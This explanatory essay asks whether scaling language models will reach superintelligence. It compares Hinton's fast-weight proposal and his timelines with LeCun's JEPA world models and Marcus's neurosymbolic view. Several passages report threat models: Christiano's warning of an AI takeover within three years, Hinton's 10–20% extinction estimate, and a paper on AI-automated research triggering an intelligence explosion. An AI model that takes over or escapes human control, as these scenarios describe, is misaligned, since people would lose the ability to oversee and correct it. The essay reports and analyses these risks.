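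Jimmy Ba, Hinton and colleagues built a network of this kind in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016). Beside its ordinary weights it has a second set, A, which changes at every step:

Aₜ = λAₜ₋₁ + ηhₜhₜᵀ

Here hₜ is the list of the units' activities at step t. The product hₜhₜᵀ multiplies every unit's activity by every other's, so connections between units that are active together grow stronger. η sets how strongly the network records the current step, and λ, which is below 1, sets how much of the old record remains after each step.

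Suppose "cucumber" activates units 1 and 2 at strength 1, with η = 0.5 and λ = 0.9. The fast weight between them becomes 0.5. Ten steps later, if neither unit has been active since, the weight has faded to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. If noise now hides half the word and only unit 1 responds, the fast weight passes 0.17 to unit 2 and helps the network complete the pattern.

Ba's team tested the idea on strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the network has to remember that 9 followed c. With only 20 hidden units, the fast-weight network was nearly always right, while ordinary recurrent networks of that size mostly failed.

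Large models lack fast weights mainly because of how chips work. A chip normally processes many texts in a batch, so it can fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all of them. Fast weights depend on what the network has just read, so every text needs its own set. A layer with 100 million weights takes up 200 megabytes at 16 bits each. For a batch of 1,000 texts, the chip would have to fetch 200 gigabytes of fast weights instead of 200 megabytes of shared ones. A brain doesn't have this problem because it handles only one stream of experience. Hinton had hoped that chips from the British company Graphcore would make fast weights practical by processing cases one at a time, but that hasn't worked out. He expects fast weights to succeed when hardware uses conductances as weights, which would bring back the analog machines he gave up on.

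### Whether attention already does the job

A transformer can remember "cucumber" without fast weights, because attention can directly access any word still in its context (the text the model can draw on at one time).

The two methods are closely related. When the fast weights act on a present state q, the result is

Aₜq = η Σ λᵗ⁻ˢ hₛ(hₛ · q),

where the sum runs over all past steps s. Each past state hₛ contributes in proportion to its match with the present one, hₛ · q, and older states count for less. Attention also compares a query with stored keys, and the 2016 paper made this connection itself. In 2021 Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed that a simplified form, linear attention, is mathematically equivalent to a fast-weight network.

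Ordinary attention keeps a separate record of every token, which makes it precise, but a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Fast weights take up the same space however long the text is, but they blur memories together. Some developers now combine the two. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, mixes layers of linear attention with ordinary ones.

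Attention therefore does most of what Hinton wants for memories that last a few minutes. Neither attention nor fast weights can keep memories for days or months, because the context and the fast weights both disappear without changing the permanent weights. Developers can save notes and put them back into the context later, but this doesn't change the permanent weights either, so it is more like keeping a diary than learning a skill.

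Hinton had not changed his mind by May 2026. "What they're missing at present is fast weights," he told Workday. He added that fast weights are how the brain "manages to compete with transformers", since they store recent history efficiently. That wording suggests that fast weights help the brain do something transformers already do well. This is a reason to expect fast weights to make models cheaper and more adaptable, but only a weak reason to think that superintelligence requires them.

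### How soon

Hinton used to think that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. After early 2023 he spoke of five to 20 years, according to the Chinese profile *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026). He shortened his estimate because he changed his mind about the brain. If brains worked better than digital networks, as he had believed, researchers still had to discover why. He came to think that digital networks already worked better and were only somewhat smaller, so much of the remaining gap was size, and companies were already building larger models. GPT-4's ability to explain jokes and reason in several steps also impressed him.

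Counted from 2023, the range is 2028 to 2043. Summaries often give only the early end of the range. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that Hinton expects superintelligence "in as little as five years".

In May 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he predicted that AI would overtake the world's best mathematicians within a decade. AI's results in mathematics since then make that look cautious. He expected AI to take longer to match Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years" but within about 20. That could be as late as 2046, slightly beyond his earlier range, though matching Einstein is a harder test than being smarter than most people.

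His statements in the autumn of 2026 sound much more urgent, but several of them concern the time left to prepare rather than when superintelligence will arrive. In the October podcast interview, Hinton said that there might be only one or two years to put regulation and safety testing in place. In a *Guardian* interview the same month, he said that "we only have a couple of years to adapt" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). If AI began to speed up its own development in two years and became superintelligent in ten, regulators could miss their best chance to act long before superintelligence arrived.

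Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity is a probability, not a date. When Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific.

He also seems to have shortened his forecast. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, but gave no new number, according to Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*. At the same event, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Later that month, Hinton told the Channel 4 journalist Siobhan Kennedy that AI was close to being able to develop its own successor without human help, as she reported in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026).

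### AI that does AI research

Hinton had put his name to a longer account of that possibility, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, on September 28, 2026. More than 20 people wrote it, including Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that AI systems helping to build better ones could set off a feedback loop and compress years of progress into months or less.

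*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) summarised their evidence. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The authors acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and that computing power, data, training time and tasks that are hard to automate could all slow the loop.

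Those bottlenecks limit how much AI can speed up progress. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, progress becomes at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. At 26%, that is only 1.35 times. To fit a year's progress into a month, AI would have to take over about 92% of the work, and the last few tasks still left to people would determine the overall speed.

Scaling could also be enough indirectly, if larger versions of current models can automate AI research. These models might lack something essential to superintelligence, such as practical fast weights, but still be good enough researchers to find it. The resulting superintelligence would have a new architecture, invented by scaled-up versions of current models.

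Hinton's experience with GPT supports only part of this. GPT proposed and ran the wake-sleep experiments, but he supplied the idea. To find a new architecture without people, models would have to come up with such ideas themselves.

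## Why LeCun and Marcus say new architectures are needed

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus say making language models larger will not produce human-level intelligence, but they disagree with Hinton about different things. LeCun still expects intelligent machines to be neural networks trained by backpropagation, but he objects to what today's networks learn to predict. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks also need explicit symbols and rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first human-level AI may come from within deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

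### What a child sees

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to found the company AMI Labs. In a debate with the Google DeepMind physicist Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he compared a language model with a small child. A large model trains on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. At five bytes a word, that is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as a child takes in through the optic nerve by the age of four. Children learn within months that objects fall and that hidden objects still exist, yet no robot can clear a dinner table. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun made the same comparison at a Paris conference in July 2026.

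The byte count overstates how much information the child has to learn from, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. Children born blind receive almost none of this data and still learn to reason. The comparison also supports training on video, which Hinton favours too, more than it supports a new architecture. Brown saw no sign that progress was levelling off, and pointed out that models could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

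LeCun must therefore also claim that the method that works for words fails on video, because nobody can list every possible next frame. He and Hinton described this difficulty together in 2021. Suppose a leaf is fluttering, so that one pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the next frame. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by guessing 0.5, a grey that is never right. Its average squared error is then 0.25, however large the network is.

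Newer video models avoid the blur. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until one plausible picture is left, so it never has to list the alternatives. In September 2026 the company World Labs introduced a model that combines diffusion with a transformer and works with text, images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that performance improves with more training computation. This weakens LeCun's claim that predicting pixels doesn't work, but a realistic video can still get the physics wrong. World Labs had written that Google's Genie 3 and one of its own earlier models showed "what a viewer would see, not what is", according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

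### Errors that compound

A language model writes one token at a time and builds on what it has already written. In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that this makes long answers unreliable. If each token has a probability e of introducing an unrecoverable error, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, only 37% of 100-token answers would be correct.

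The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but models trained to reason at length often correct their earlier mistakes. If a model corrects nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% per step, and about 90% of 100-step answers are correct. At 1,000 steps, the share of correct answers is back to 37%, so correcting a fixed share of errors makes longer answers possible, but accuracy still falls as answers get longer.

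An outside check helps much more. If each attempt has a 37% chance of success and software rejects every wrong answer, ten independent attempts give at least one correct answer 99% of the time. The argument is therefore weakest in mathematics and programming, and stronger for long tasks that are hard to check.

### Acting without a world model

LeCun also says that language models can't plan. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that almost none of the current AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants agents to have a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an imagined action. An agent could then try out many plans in its world model and carry out the best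 one.

Experiments have given mixed evidence on whether models learn this from prediction alone. In one that Transformer describes, researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it the board or the rules, and its internal activity came to represent the board. In another, researchers trained transformers on driving directions in New York City. The models predicted the turns almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal activity was full of impossible routes.

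Agents can partly make up for poor foresight with feedback. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. This works when mistakes do little harm and can be undone, which is often not the case for a robot.

LeCun accepts that some systems built on language models search for answers by producing many candidates and using a second network to choose among them. In an interview with the Google executive James Manyika, he called these systems "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models) and their search "very primitive" (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). He thinks a machine should search among abstract representations instead of strings of words.

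### Predicting a summary of what comes next

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The versions built for planning learn in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the current image into a vector.
2. A predictor network takes this vector and an action, and predicts the vector of the next image.
3. The encoder turns the real next image into a vector, and backpropagation adjusts the networks to make the prediction closer to it.

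Training can change the encoder too, so the encoder can learn to leave out details the predictor can't predict, such as the movement of the fluttering leaf. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules.

Training can also fail if the encoder gives every image the same vector. The prediction is then always perfect, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is one of the main difficulties in training a JEPA, according to *LeWorldModel* (2026). One remedy is a penalty that forces the vectors to spread out.

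To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for the actions whose predicted result is closest to it. This is faster because the system doesn't have to generate the frames in between. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a JEPA from Meta needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a method that generated pixels needed about four minutes. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence for LeCun's reasoning about noise, finding that predicting vectors was more robust when the observations were unpredictable.

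### What LeCun's company has shown

AMI Labs is building world models of this kind for uses such as robotics, healthcare and industrial control. Its clearest published result is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), which LeCun co-wrote. *H-JEPA* stacks several JEPAs and tests them on a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to find its way through a maze. The top level plans a rough route and passes subgoals down, and the bottom level chooses the leg movements. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation used for planning. The higher levels kept track of the ant's position and dropped the details of its legs, which is the kind of abstraction LeCun had predicted.

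Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that errors compound in a JEPA with a single timescale, so LeCun's objection to language models applies to his own approach. They address this by taking longer steps. In the three-level system, one top-level step covers four of the smallest steps, so 100 predictions become 25. If the error rate stayed at 1% per prediction, the chance of getting them all right would rise from 37% to 78%. However, longer predictions are usually harder, and a mistake at the top can misdirect every level below, as *WARP-JEPA* (2026) points out.

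Adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%, and a three-level version did badly at pushing a block, probably because the training recordings were too short. The success rates all come from simulations. With video from real robots, the team compared the system's plans with recordings but did not let it control a robot.

Other groups have extended JEPA. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a small JEPA to propose actions as well as predict their results. In simulated tasks with distant goals, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for an earlier JEPA. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on robot data and tested them on real robot arms. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept hold of the object, while smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident and dropped it.

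RoboJEPA brings LeCun's position closer to Hinton's than their public statements suggest. Its predictor is a transformer, and Zholus and colleagues could forecast how its prediction error would fall with more computation. They also trained it on its own predictions to stop errors from building up. The important change is in the training objective, and scaling still helps after researchers make it.

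AMI Labs has produced much less than the companies LeCun criticises. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but had released no product or model by August, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*. LeCun hoped for industrial uses in 2027. The company's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, has said that world models complement language models rather than replace them. At Brown, LeCun said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

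### Marcus and the case for symbols

Marcus's main argument is that neural networks generalise poorly outside their training data. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he gave the example of a basic network trained to copy binary numbers but shown only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1011, a person who has understood the rule answers 1011, but the network tends to answer 1010.

The network failed because backpropagation changes each weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last digit was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it never changed, and the network could not learn what to do with a 1 there. A rule such as "for any x, output x" works for every digit, including ones the learner has never seen in that position. Marcus uses "symbol" to mean a variable like x, which can stand for anything.

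Transformers mostly avoid this problem because they use the same weights at every position in a text, so a model that learns to copy a word in one place can copy it in another. Their designers built in this sharing, which supports Marcus's view that structure matters, though it doesn't show that the structure has to consist of explicit symbols.

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them, and that larger models would remain unreliable. He recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The title soon looked wrong, because GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than GPT-3. His point about what scaling laws measure is still correct.

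Marcus now says that the industry is starting to agree with him. In early 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he bet there was another architecture to find that would be as large an advance as the transformer. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treated this as an admission of defeat. But in the passage Marcus quotes, Altman says that a better architecture probably exists, not that progress depends on finding it.

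Hinton has long rejected the idea that thinking requires symbols inside the machine. In his 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said that people imagine the mind works on symbols because they write things down in symbols, but that the brain contains large vectors of neural activity. According to Marcus's 2022 essay, Hinton also told European leaders that investing in symbolic AI would be a huge mistake, like investing in petrol engines in the age of electric cars.

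Hinton and Marcus's latest public disagreement was about whether AI models are conscious beings, not whether they need new architectures. Hinton said in May 2026 that companies were creating new beings, and Marcus replied that they were creating "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings", as Lichtenberg reported. Marcus was arguing that a model can talk like a conscious being without being one. Even if he is right, a model without conscious experience could still outperform people at intellectual work.

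### Do tools prove Marcus right?

Marcus has a stronger argument based on how companies now use language models. In a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he pointed out that leading models do better when they can write and run computer code. A model may make mistakes when it multiplies two long numbers directly, but it can write a line of code that multiplies any two numbers correctly. Code consists of explicit symbols and rules, so Marcus counts the combination of a language model and code as neurosymbolic. In 2022 he made the same claim about AlphaGo, Hinton's favourite example, because it combined neural networks with traditional search.

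This is a fair description of the whole system, but the neural network still has to understand the problem, write the code and interpret the result. A mathematician's use of a calculator doesn't show that the brain contains one. Similarly, a network's use of external symbolic tools is consistent with Hinton's view of what happens inside the network.

Some companies are trying to integrate language models more deeply with symbolic systems. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that a language model is like a dense net that always has some holes. His company combines a language model with a symbolic system meant to produce new scientific ideas. When an engineer asked it for a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, it proposed a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the same problem to an ordinary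 language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar, so the example doesn't show that the symbolic part added anything.

### The mathematics of 2026

The most impressive evidence for systems built on neural networks comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI was used to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. In papers dated December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

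After learning to predict text, leading models generally go through a second stage of training that rewards them for solving problems whose answers software can check. Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. The models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and many can use tools.

Hinton, LeCun and Marcus can therefore each cite the results as support. The results fit Hinton's prediction that models would improve fastest where they could test their own conjectures, and the networks still learn by backpropagation. LeCun can reply that systems which search and check are no longer pure language models, and that mathematics, like language, is made of symbols and reveals little about the physical world. Marcus can point to the use of Lean, a symbolic proof checker.

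The results are stronger evidence against the critics' predictions about what such systems can achieve than against their views about what the systems need. If LeCun excludes every model that searches, his claim about pure language models may be true, but it no longer applies to the systems that companies are building. The results also don't show that scale alone was enough. To test that, a laboratory would have to remove the reward training, the long reasoning and the tools one at a time, and see how much a larger model could do without them.

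Google DeepMind's October 2026 report gives more direct evidence for scale. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that the lab credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organisational investment. The lab did not credit a new architecture. But some of the extra computation may have gone into reward training instead of a larger network.

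### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the set from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average for these five fell to 86%.

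Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. A model that misreads a picture can't easily correct the mistake by reasoning for longer. These results are some of the best evidence for LeCun's view, since the models had trained on images and still made these errors. But more visual data or a better image encoder could fix the problem, and neither requires giving up word prediction.

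The drop to 86% may support Marcus, because a system that had grasped the underlying rule should not fail when the wording changes, but random slips could produce a similar drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would be right five times in a row only 86% of the time. The single-try scores are also very high for questions that researchers chose because models had failed them. The weaknesses critics describe are real, but newer models have fewer of them.

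### How long a new architecture might take

Even if the critics are right, superintelligence may not be far away. Demis Hassabis, whose company builds some of the largest models, said at Davos in January 2026 that human-level AI might need one or two more breakthroughs, but he still expected it within five to 10 years, Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). The missing abilities Hassabis listed included learning from a few examples, learning continuously and better long-term memory, which overlap with the gaps Hinton has described.

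Astral Codex Ten roughly estimates the chance of a successor to the transformer using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time tend to last longer. In its simplest form, the law gives something that has lasted T years a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. The transformer is nine years old, so it has a 9/12, or 75%, chance of going another three years without a successor of equal importance, and a 25% chance of having one by then. The estimate rests on very few past breakthroughs, and the next one might not be the one superintelligence needs. But a laboratory that found the right architecture would already have the computers to scale it up.
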